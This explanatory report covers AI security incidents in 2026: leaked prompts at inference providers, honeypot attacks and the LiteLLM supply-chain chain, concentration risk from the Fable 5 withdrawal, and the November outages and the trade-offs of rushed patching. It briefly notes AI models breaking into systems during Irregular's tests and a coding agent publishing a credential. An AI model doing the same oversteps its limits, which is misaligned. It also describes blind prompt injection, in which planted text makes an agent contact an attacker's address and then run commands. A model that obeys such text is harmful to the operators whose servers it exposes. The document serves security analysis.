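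The Chinese developer MiniMax gave a more innocent explanation for opened links, saying that its security monitoring had extracted web links from some requests and automatically visited some of them. It also said it had found no sign of prompts reaching third parties. Dragos didn't name the lab, so it is unclear whether MiniMax was explaining the same events. A scanner could explain a large number of opened links, but not why people shared one in a chat. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

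The strongest outside confirmation that strangers obtained prompts is *Security event* (2026), in which the provider Together AI tells customers that some prompts sent in June and July leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains how the leak happened. One of the company's AI coding agents published a login credential in a public code repository. The credential opened a private store of customer prompts that Together AI had collected for testing, and an outsider downloaded samples from it. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

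Canary tokens undercount theft, because a thief who reads a prompt but never tries the planted key leaves no trace. They can also overcount it, because a security scanner that opens a planted link looks much like a person snooping. The three breached providers don't give a breach rate for the industry, because Dragos tested popular services rather than a random sample. Dragos, which sells security products, withheld the providers' names, so outsiders can check its claims only where a provider has admitted the breach.

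Two other inference providers reported break-ins in the same month. On 8 November an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, free software for running models, to get into NEAR AI's servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users and retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. The intruder could also have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI disclosed its second incident, which exposed customer data and some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking program.

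### Ninety days of attacks on trap servers

The cloud security company Wiz studied attacks on AI software that firms run themselves. Its report *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes what happened to the company's honeypots, machines whose only purpose is to attract attackers. The honeypots ran popular AI software, including the gateway LiteLLM, several tools for building agents, and Ollama, a program for running models.

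| Component | What attackers did | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's login check | Sent a one-character password, which a flaw made the server accept | To list the available models |
| LiteLLM's page for testing tool connectors | Entered a fake connector whose start-up command downloaded a program | To mine cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM's working memory | Read the master key out of the running program | To control the gateway and use its model accounts |
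| Agents built with LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI or Node-RED | Apparently sent prompts telling the agent to run a command | To mine cryptocurrency |
| Langflow, a tool for building agents | Hid a program in a folder named like one that Claude Code creates | To mine cryptocurrency unnoticed |

Some of these attackers knew the software well. LiteLLM's master key was not in any file on disk, so the attackers had to know where the running program kept it. The fake connector sent back a valid reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed while the mining program kept running. Outside researchers have linked Qilin, a gang that locks victims' data and demands payment, to a version of this attack that needs no login.

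The attacks on agents used what Wiz calls blind prompt injection. The attacker can't see the agent's reply, so the planted text tells the agent to contact an internet address that the attacker watches. If a request arrives there, the attacker knows that the agent obeyed and can send it the real commands. Wiz saw the commands run but did not capture any of the prompts, so it reconstructed a likely one from published examples. There is good evidence that hostile commands ran on the servers, but the evidence that prompt injection caused this is weaker.

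Most of the attackers wanted computing power or keys. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers studied AI chat logs that hackers had accidentally left online. They found that some hackers appeared to be using stolen company accounts instead of paying for their own.

Wiz gives no total number of attacks, and it too sells protection against them. A honeypot is also an easy target by design, so the study shows what attackers do with an exposed server but little about how often they get into a guarded one. Real servers may not be much harder to break into, though, because many AI tools require no password unless the owner sets one up, according to Wiz. It advises treating any server running such a tool without one on the open internet as already compromised.

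### The LiteLLM compromise and what followed

The attackers in Wiz's study exploited flaws in individual copies of LiteLLM. Earlier in 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised the LiteLLM project itself, and the consequences eventually reached a leading AI developer. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes the chain of events:

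1. TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, which other organisations use in their own systems.
2. A different group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. It allegedly took about four terabytes of data.
3. The stolen data revealed how Anthropic organises its files and names its models. Another group used this to guess the online location of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users, and gained access to it.

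Mercor now faces several class actions over exposed personal information, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company. The people who reached Claude Mythos could use the model, which is much less serious than copying its weights. But they gained access through a weakness at Anthropic's supplier, which came from a free program the supplier used.

Wiz advises firms to install fixes immediately, because attackers often exploit a flaw as soon as its fix appears in public code. Installing fixes this quickly leaves little time to check each new version for tampering.

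### What attackers can now do

In real attacks, AI has mostly made attackers faster. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is shortening attacks but not creating new types. In one case it describes, a criminal group used AI agents to find ways past the software that monitors a company's computers for intruders. The agents quickly did work that would have taken a human developer weeks. Cisco's researchers found hackers of all skill levels using AI to write malicious software and look for flaws, though their sample includes only hackers careless enough to leave their logs online. According to the November newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), Google has since reported criminals running software that finds and exploits flaws without human supervision.

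### Why published totals mislead

An incident database can only include events that somebody has noticed and disclosed. The breaches that Dragos found began in July, but a database built from public reports would have shown nothing until November and then a sudden cluster. A rising count may therefore mean more attacks, better detection or more disclosure by victims.

It is also hard to say what counts as one incident. In late July, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four developers told the public separately, with Google last. Irregular regards all of it as one issue. It was also not an attack on an AI system, because the models were the ones breaking in.

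At the other extreme, some totals count every contact with a server. Enterprise Security Tech describes a campaign that began on 28 December 2025, in which the senders used two internet addresses to send messages such as "hi" to more than 70 model endpoints to learn which models would answer. The campaign produced over 80,000 sessions in eleven days, though the senders were not trying to break in.

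| Event | Ways to count it |
|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | Four disclosures, one issue, or no attacks on AI systems |
| Breaches that Dragos found | Three providers, or perhaps only two attackers |
| The LiteLLM chain | One compromised program, or three break-ins by different groups |
| Together AI's leak | One accident by an agent, or one theft by an outsider |
| The December probing | 80,000 sessions, two internet addresses, or no break-ins |

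Databases mix attacks with accidents and misuse partly because their compilers set out to record harm, whatever its cause. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on press reports, covers harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, such as a crash by a self-driving car or a fraud with a cloned voice. Stolen prompts that have not yet hurt anyone fit this definition less easily. An incident may also have two causes, as at Together AI, or a cause that is still unknown when someone writes the entry.

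Incident databases can show that a kind of attack has happened at least once, and their cases are useful for training staff. But estimating how often an attack happens also requires knowing how many AI systems were exposed and for how long, which these databases don't record.

### Which harms are documented

Most of the documented harm is loss of confidentiality. Strangers have read customers' prompts, tried the passwords they found there, and taken users' details and agents' logs. There is also direct evidence of stolen computing power, though it comes from trap servers. The losses to real victims are much less clear. The AWS accounts in the Dragos study were empty, and nobody has published an estimate of the cost to the customers whose prompts passed through the same machines.

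Losses of availability look minor in these cases. NEAR AI's customers lost access to its cloud service while the company dealt with the intruder. None of the cases involves the theft of a leading developer's model weights, or an essential service that stopped because its AI system was attacked.

Several other harms exist so far mainly as demonstrations. Researchers have shown that planted text can make Grok and Copilot leak private data, and that a few hundred poisoned documents can put a backdoor in a model. Nobody in the cases above is known to have used either method against real customers. Real attackers apparently sent the blind prompt injections that Wiz reported, but to servers with no real users.

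The lack of documented attacks on integrity is only weak reassurance, because a subtly wrong answer sets off neither canary tokens nor honeypots. Canary tokens reveal that someone has read a prompt, and honeypots reveal that someone has broken in. The nearest thing to a documented case is a marketplace seller that was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt it handled, so the model received different text from what the customer had sent. Dragos found this while tracing about 2,000 routes that requests could take, which few customers would do.

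## How could the failure of one AI system disrupt many services?

One failure can disrupt many services if they rely on the same provider, or if their products use the same model and so share its mistakes. It can also spread when automated systems react to each other too fast for people to step in, or when a wrong result passes unnoticed from one service to the next. The best real-world test so far came in June 2026, when a US government order made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. The one study that measured the effect on users' work found almost none, but the models had been on sale for only three days by then.

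### Many services, one provider

Suppose a town's clinic, pharmacy and ambulance dispatcher each buy an AI product from a different company. If all three companies send their requests to the same model provider, a fault there can stop all three services at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate systems.

The clinic may not know that it shares a provider with the dispatcher. In its commentary *Total Recall*, the research and advisory firm Forrester tells companies to find out which models are inside each tool they buy and whether the vendor has tested a fallback. Buying the same model from several cloud companies doesn't help much. The June withdrawal also removed the model from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

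The most capable models come from a few firms in the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that those two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. That makes it hard for other countries to host a replacement at short notice. The figure doesn't show how many hospitals or banks would stop operating if one particular provider failed.

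### Many products, the same mistakes

Suppose 50 pharmacies use AI checkers that each screen for 200 dangerous drug pairs but miss one. If the checkers run on unrelated models, they mostly miss different pairs, so a patient turned away by one pharmacy would probably be turned away by the next. If they all run on the same model, they all miss the same pair. The total number of gaps is 50 either way, but with a shared model, a dangerous prescription for that pair passes the check at every pharmacy, and getting a second pharmacy to check it doesn't help.

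Shared models also benefit attackers, because someone who finds a line of text that fools one recruiter's CV scorer can use it on every recruiter whose product runs on the same model.

A provider can also accidentally change many products at once. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) mentions a quality problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, between 16 and 20 April 2026. It affected both Opus 4.6 and the newly released Opus 4.7, so customers who switched back to the older model would still have had the problem.

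Different models may also make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same public text and sometimes on other models' answers. A service that switches models to avoid an error may therefore get the same error from the new model.

### Automated systems reacting to each other

The standard example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. With US share prices already falling, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The two US market regulators explained in a joint report that September what happened next. The program aimed to sell 9% of whatever volume had traded in the previous minute, at any price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the selling program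 sped up. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, for example:

9% × 20,000 = 1,800 sold per minute, and 9% × 40,000 = 3,600 sold per minute.

In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed programs traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Many other firms' software stopped trading because prices were moving too fast, which left even fewer buyers, and a few shares briefly sold for a penny. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss. The futures began to recover after the exchange's own software halted trading in them for five seconds.

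Each program did roughly what its owner designed it to do. A trader in London, Navinder Sarao, was also manipulating the market that day, and later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders. Economists disagree about how much those orders mattered.

None of these programs was a language model, but Thapa and colleagues expect similar chains of failures where AI systems help to control infrastructure. In one example, an attacker corrupts an AI forecast of electricity demand, the grid operator schedules the wrong amount of power, and protective switches disconnect equipment one after another. A chain of software decisions may take seconds, whereas failures of physical equipment may take hours to spread, which gives operators time to respond. A power grid also can't be paused for five seconds while people decide what to do.

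### Quiet corruption

A service can also keep running but give wrong results. In the hypothetical case of the grid assistant with the corrupted manual, the harm spreads after the tired engineer accepts the assistant's advice. The resulting change puts extra strain on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same false information.

The pharmacy's tampered checker would disrupt other services in the same way. It marks an unsafe prescription as safe, a hospital imports that record, and a care home copies it from the hospital. Restoring a clean drug list repairs the checker but leaves the false records at the hospital and the care home. Someone has to trace and correct them, and may first have to work out when the tampering began.

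Users have difficulty noticing when an AI model's answers get worse. At its launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help with some requests about building advanced AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the company's documentation as saying that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they affected 0.03% of developers. Ready, who runs a small travel app, objects that a programmer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or the hidden limit had taken effect. Anthropic imposed these limits as a policy, but users would face the same problem if an attacker weakened a model's answers.

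### What the August 2026 review found

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure. They found that 157 of them deal with the new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, and only 23 with how failures spread between systems. Their own discussion of this spread cites just five works. They call the evidence sparse and warn that their counts show what people have written about, not how often things happen.

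One reason for the gap is that researchers usually test one contained system, while real infrastructure crosses companies and industries. Another is that operators may have nowhere to report what they see. Participants in CSET's 2024 workshop knew of no established channel for sharing information about AI security and wanted clarity on what counts as an AI incident. A small cascade could therefore have happened without anyone recording it as one.

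| Claim in the review | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Failures in one kind of infrastructure can spread to another | Long-established research on links between power, communications and other networks |
| A fault in a shared model can hit many operators at once | The way the services are connected; the June 2026 withdrawal is a real example for loss of access, though not for corrupted answers |
| Failures involving AI can spread faster than operators can respond | Reasoning from the speed of automated decisions, plus the flash crash as a precedent with simpler programs |
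| Protective AI systems can make a disturbance worse | Reasoning about feedback between systems, with very little direct evidence |

The first two claims are well enough supported to base plans on. The other two are plausible, and the possible harm is large enough to justify testing them, but nobody can yet estimate how likely either is to be true.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

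At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, the company switched both models off for everyone, while its other models kept running.

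The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws, but still trained a new filter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary contingency plans cover failures of the provider, not a withdrawal like this one, which the law required and the provider had no power to reverse. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no remedy under their contracts.

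Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably includes people who had access but never used it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses which had built the models into live work stopped mid-task. Forrester thinks a substantial effect on large firms is unlikely, because most had not yet connected the models to their products. Both accounts could be true if the weekend's disruption hit a few early users and most firms had barely started using the models, but neither includes a count of the businesses affected.

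About 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban, arguing that it weakened defenders, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but it had not publicly explained how it was choosing them, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026).

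**What people switched to**

Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Claude Code can label a programmer's work with a line naming the model that helped, and the study relied on these labels. The table shows how often each model appeared in the labels on these programmers' contributions to public software projects.

| Period | Named Fable 5 | What else the data show |
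|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June, available | 82.3% | These three days defined the group |
| 12 June to 1 July, withdrawn | 0.9% | 74.6% named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model |
| 2 to 15 July, available again | 26.9% | Most of the work stayed with other models |

Opus 4.8 scores 10.8 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on a standard programming test, but the switch made little difference to finished work. Hua measured the share of the programmers' contributions that were merged, meaning added to the project, within seven days. To account for slow weeks that affected everybody, Hua compared the group with 8,908 programmers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Having Fable 5 raised the share merged by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 1.4-point decrease to a 4.3-point increase. The number of contributions didn't drop either, with each programmer opening an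 average of 4.8 a day before the release and 5.0 a day during the withdrawal.

Hua attributes this to programmers mostly handing over tasks that the older model can already do. Merges are a crude measure, though. In a sample of about 2,000 contributions, the programmers had merged 95% themselves, so a merge shows only that the author considered the work finished. They were already merging over 90% before the release, which left little room for the rate to rise.

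The loss the study tested was also easy to work around. Three-quarters of the labelled work moved to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model available through the same tool and account. An outage at Anthropic itself would have made that model unavailable too. A programmer whose assistant gets worse can also spend an extra hour on a task, but a dispatcher with a caller on the line can't.

**What is still unknown.** The government has not published the order or stated its legal basis, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), so other providers' customers can't tell what would trigger another one. None of these accounts includes a measure of what the security teams lost or the number of people who unknowingly used the models through another company's product. They also don't identify any hospital, utility or emergency service that had to change how it worked, perhaps because none did, though nobody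 seems to have kept track.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Hua's results are the best evidence that customers can replace a model, and customers may also be getting better at it. Yash Patel, head of the AI company Applied Compute, said he had heard more from firms that wanted to use several models in the month before mid-June than in the whole previous year (李, 2026, *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*).

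A model is harder to replace when it does more than draft text or code for someone to check. An agent that handles insurance claims relies on how a particular model uses tools and follows instructions, and a substitute may behave differently in untested ways. Gartner, another advisory firm, told clients in June not to rely on the automatic fallback to Anthropic's older models, and to pause any work that couldn't tolerate lower quality or changed behaviour. A marketing department can reasonably follow that advice, but an essential service needs a substitute it has already tested, from a provider with enough spare capacity when many other customers are switching too.

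The second argument is that few essential services would stop today if a language model failed. Infrastructure operators have used AI for years, but CSET's workshop report describes mainly older kinds that make predictions and spot unusual activity, often inside security products. The report recommends caution about using newer AI for critical tasks. If operators followed that advice, a chatbot failure would cause little more than inconvenience.

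This is probably the strongest objection for now, but it may not last. Anthropic has announced a partnership with the consultancy TCS to build products on Claude for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. Another partnership, with DXC Technology, will put Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. If the June order had come after two years of such work, the objection that the models were too new would not have held.

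The third argument is that a few large providers may be safer than many small ones. A large provider can afford a full-time security team and a second data centre. A small organisation that runs its own AI software may not even have set a password. The difficulty is that fewer failures in total can still mean worse ones. Take 100 hospitals and two invented failure rates:

| | Each hospital runs its own AI system | All 100 use one large provider |
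|---|---|---|
| Downtime per hospital | 20 hours a year | 5 hours a year |
| Total downtime | 2,000 hospital-hours | 500 hospital-hours |
| Time with five or more hospitals down at once | About 2 minutes a year, if failures are independent | 5 hours a year |

The large provider is four times better for each hospital. But a hospital in trouble normally sends its ambulances to another, and for five hours a year all the hospitals would be in trouble at once. For shops, which don't cover for each other, the large provider would be the better choice. A good security team also can't protect customers against every cause of failure. It could not have prevented the June order, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that the leading developers borrow far more than they earn, which exposes them to a loss of investor confidence.

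### What data would settle the matter

Surveys of AI use don't measure dependence precisely enough to decide between these views. That would require a list for each essential service showing which models it uses, including those inside products it buys, who provides them and whose data centres they run in. Forrester wants companies to ask their suppliers for this kind of list. A hospital would find its own list useful, but only the combined lists for a region would show whether its hospitals, pharmacies and ambulance service all depend on one provider.

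The lists would then have to separate serious dependence from trivial dependence. Gartner advises companies to rank affected work by how critical it is, how much the AI does on its own, how easily people can undo its actions and how much depends on the particular model. A drill would be a better test than a ranking. In a drill, the service would switch off its AI system on an ordinary day, and then on a busy one, and record whether it stays within its impact tolerance.

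To test for shared errors, researchers could give several models the same past cases from a real service and count how often they fail on the same ones. Suppose two models each get 5% of cases wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 0.25% of cases (5% × 5%). If both are wrong on 4%, the second model fails on 80% of the cases the first gets wrong, so it is a poor check on the first. To test for quiet corruption, an operator could plant a known error in a test copy of its data and time how long staff take to find it.

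If most essential services coped with losing their largest AI provider in drills, that would be good evidence that concentration is tolerable, whatever the provider's market share. But a town would have a serious problem if its clinic, pharmacy and dispatcher all failed together, even if very few of its businesses used AI.

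## What did the outages of November 2026 show about rushed repairs?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, technical failures disrupted the services of at least nine large American organisations. None of the nine reported an attack. In at least five cases, the trouble followed a change or test by the operator or its contractor. Some officials and bankers blamed a rush to fix security flaws that AI had found. The evidence for that explanation is good for one outage, at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. It is weaker for the banks and poor for the rest. Still, anyone who runs an AI system now has to choose more often between installing a fix at once and testing it first.

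### Six days of failures

The table draws mainly on *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a list by a software engineer who studies outages, and on EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). A dash means that neither account gives a duration.

| Date | Service | Duration | What stopped or slowed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | 23 hours 50 minutes | Email, Teams meetings and other office software worldwide | A hidden defect in gateway servers |
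| 13 November | US air traffic control | About 4 hours 45 minutes | Nearly all departing flights in the country | A new router in Arkansas |
| 13 November | Workday | – | Payroll and timekeeping at customer firms | An error in its recovery site |
| 13 November | Anthropic | – | Claude and Claude Code, which returned more errors than usual | None given |
| 16 November | United Airlines | About 1.5 hours | Pilots' apps, including final aircraft weights | None given |
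| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Normal again later that day | Some payments, including those to and from other banks | A software bug in its own hardware |
| 17 November | NSA | – | A classified internal network | A software patch |
| 17 November | Apple | Over by 6 p.m. Eastern time | Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | – | Signing in to its website and app | None reported |

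Microsoft's outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). New Zealand stopped processing visas. *Microsoft Outage hits global operations* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that a jail in Colorado could take bail payments only in person because its staff no longer received the emails that confirm online payments. Copilot also went down, although the fault was in ordinary gateway servers, not in its model.

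In its final *Post Incident Report* (2026), Microsoft traced the failure to a defect in the Windows software on those servers. *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the defect arrived in July with a fix for the gateways and had no visible effect for more than three months. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers would normally have coped with all three conditions. With the defect present, they stopped responding, and at the worst point more than 80% were out of action.

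The air traffic failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time the next day. Radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide stop, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures until 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, disrupting travel for over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026).

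Duffy and the FAA trace the trouble to El Dorado, Arkansas, where a contractor, L3Harris, was installing a router. The officials and companies involved disagree about what went wrong:

- FAA head Bryan Bedford blames a bad installation. L3Harris had tried and failed to install the router in October. On 13 November, a technician had trouble again because of an undiscovered fault in a fibre-optic line, and "ultimately forced it through". This sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line and across the network, according to Newsday's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).
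- Duffy blames the way L3Harris configured the router, and poor monitoring of the network.
- L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says years of testing had not revealed.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, according to *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026).

Duffy also told senators that L3Harris would not hand over its network logs, which the company disputes. On 2 December the Transportation Department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing before the installation, the installation and the monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Until that investigation ends, all four accounts come from parties with a stake in its findings.

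Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, keeps a spare copy of its systems at a recovery site, ready to take over after a disaster. Programs at that site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases, apparently during a test, and left the data inconsistent. Workday then took a whole group of customers offline while it investigated. A recovery site protects a service only if mistakes there can't change the live data.

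### Were security fixes to blame?

The claim that rushed repairs caused the outages comes largely from private briefings. Three unnamed people told the *Washington Sun* that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on hurried fixes for flaws found by AI, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Banks and agencies now use AI models to search their own systems for flaws, and they know attackers have similar tools. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. A week later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly gave the same explanation for recent trouble at banks, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech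 outages* (Betz, 2026).

The number of fixes has grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 repaired about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

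Mark Giles called the outages "a bit of a coincidence". He heads research at the company that owns Downdetector, a website where people report outages. In *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026), he says that nothing really links the failures and that outages in Downdetector's American and British data have fallen since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years. Downdetector counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 American reports in a day. It normally records slightly more than one large outage a week, but it recorded four that week.

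Four large outages in one week is less surprising than it sounds. If they occurred independently at an average rate of 1.1 a week, about 2.6% of weeks, or a little over one a year, would have four or more. The count alone is therefore no evidence of a common cause. It doesn't rule one out either, because Downdetector counts complaints without identifying their causes. Downdetector also misses failures that the public never notices, such as a slow network inside the NSA.

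Hochstein checked the outages and, on 18 November, found explicit reporting of security patching only at the NSA, where a patch for recently discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, had slowed the network. The NSA mentioned only "planned maintenance". Moynihan's later statement strengthens the case that patching caused the banks' outages, but JPMorgan has described its problem only as a software bug. Banks also have some reason to prefer the patching explanation, since a repair that went wrong while protecting customers sounds better than poor maintenance.

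The other cases don't fit the theory well. The FAA was replacing old equipment, and Workday's error came from its recovery site. Microsoft's defect did come with a repair, but that repair had been running since the summer. Apple has not described its update, and Hochstein found no stated cause for the failures at Anthropic, United and Marriott.

Most of the known causes involved a change of some kind. In August, Hochstein's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (2026) listed moving to a new system and repairing a current problem among the risks that software operators can never remove. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed technical upgrades in general, ruled out coordinated or state-sponsored action, and told Americans to expect more interruptions, according to Claims Journal's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages as Systems Undergo Upgrades*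 (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has given a similar warning, as Hale (2026) reports in *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'*. If AI keeps increasing the number of necessary fixes, both warnings are probably right, even if the November cluster was mostly bad luck.

### Patching at once or testing first

Suppose a bank learns of a security flaw in its AI gateway and receives a patch. The following figures are invented to show how the choice works.

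An untested patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage that costs the bank $10 million. Testing finds faults, so this chance shrinks at a rate of 0.5 a day, which removes about 39% of the remaining risk every day. But each day without the patch also carries a chance, *h*, that an intruder gets in and causes a loss of $20 million. If the bank waits *t* days:

expected loss = $10 million × 5% × e^(−0.5*t*) + $20 million × *h* × *t*

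The first part falls as the bank waits and the second part rises. The best moment to install the patch is when another hour of testing would save exactly as much as it risks:

0.5 × $10 million × 5% × e^(−0.5*t*) = $20 million × *h*, so *t* = 2 × ln(0.0125 ÷ *h*).

If the chance of intrusion is 0.2% a day, the best delay is 2 × ln(6.25), or about 3.7 days. If it is 1% a day, the best delay is 2 × ln(1.25), or about 11 hours. Above 1.25% a day, the bank should install the patch immediately.

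| Delay | Expected loss if intrusion risk is 0.2% a day | Expected loss if it is 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Half a day | $409,000 | $489,000 |
| 1 day | $343,000 | $503,000 |
| 3.7 days | $227,000 | $819,000 |
| 7 days | $295,000 | $1,415,000 |

At the higher risk, the bank loses little by getting the first day slightly wrong, but waiting a week nearly triples its expected loss.

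The hardest number to estimate is *h*. It also changes over time, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs, and AI is making them faster at this. A bank that sees attackers exploiting the same flaw at other firms should assume its own risk has jumped.

The model also assumes that enough testing will eventually find any fault. Microsoft's defect lay dormant for over three months and appeared only when three ordinary conditions coincided, so a few more days of testing would probably have missed it. Waiting is worth less when tests can't find some faults. If these faults account for one percentage point of the bank's 5% risk, the best delay drops from 3.7 days to 3.2 days at the lower intrusion risk, and from 11 hours to zero at the higher one.

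Having many patches to check at once makes this worse. If the bank's testers are so busy that the risk in each patch falls at a rate of only 0.1 a day, the best delay at the lower intrusion risk is 2.2 days. The patch then has a 4% chance of causing an outage, compared with 0.8% when the testers had time. The bank is still making the best choice available, but its patches are five times as likely to cause an outage. This is the most convincing version of the argument that AI-found flaws will cause outages, and it doesn't depend on what happened at JPMorgan.

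### Staged rollout and quick reversal

The bank can do better by changing how it installs the patch. In a staged rollout, it installs a change on a few machines first and on the rest only if nothing breaks. Suppose it patches 10% of its machines immediately and the rest a day later, and that a day of real use exposes four out of five faulty patches. A fault caught at this stage affects a tenth of the machines and costs $1 million, while one that slips through still costs $10 million:

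5% × (80% × $1 million + 20% × $10 million) = $140,000.

The bank must add the cost of a day's risk of intrusion, because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. This adds $40,000 at the lower risk and $200,000 at the higher one.

Quick reversal means being able to return to the previous version as soon as something breaks. If this cuts the cost of any bad patch by 90%, the bank can patch every machine immediately at an expected loss of $50,000 (5% × $1 million).

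| Method | Expected loss if intrusion risk is 0.2% a day | Expected loss if it is 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every machine immediately | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Test for the best length of time, then patch every machine | $227,000 | $489,000 |
| Patch 10% immediately and the rest a day later | $180,000 | $340,000 |
| Patch every machine immediately, with quick reversal | $50,000 | $50,000 |

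The standard example of a missing first stage is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update for its monitoring software to customers worldwide at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike later began to release such updates in stages.

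Operators can also make repairs in stages during an emergency. According to status messages collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), Microsoft responded to the November outage by isolating some servers, restarting parts of them and letting traffic back in to see whether they stayed stable before trying the repair elsewhere. It now reportedly plans changes that would let it deal with major outages within an hour, according to *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage* (Giret, 2026).

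Neither method would have prevented everything that went wrong in November. L3Harris was working on only one router at a remote site, but that router shared a network with air traffic centres across the country. Starting small limits the damage only if the first machines can't disrupt the others. The operator also has to take a failure seriously. By Bedford's account, the failed attempt in October was a warning, and the technician went ahead in November without knowing what had caused that failure.

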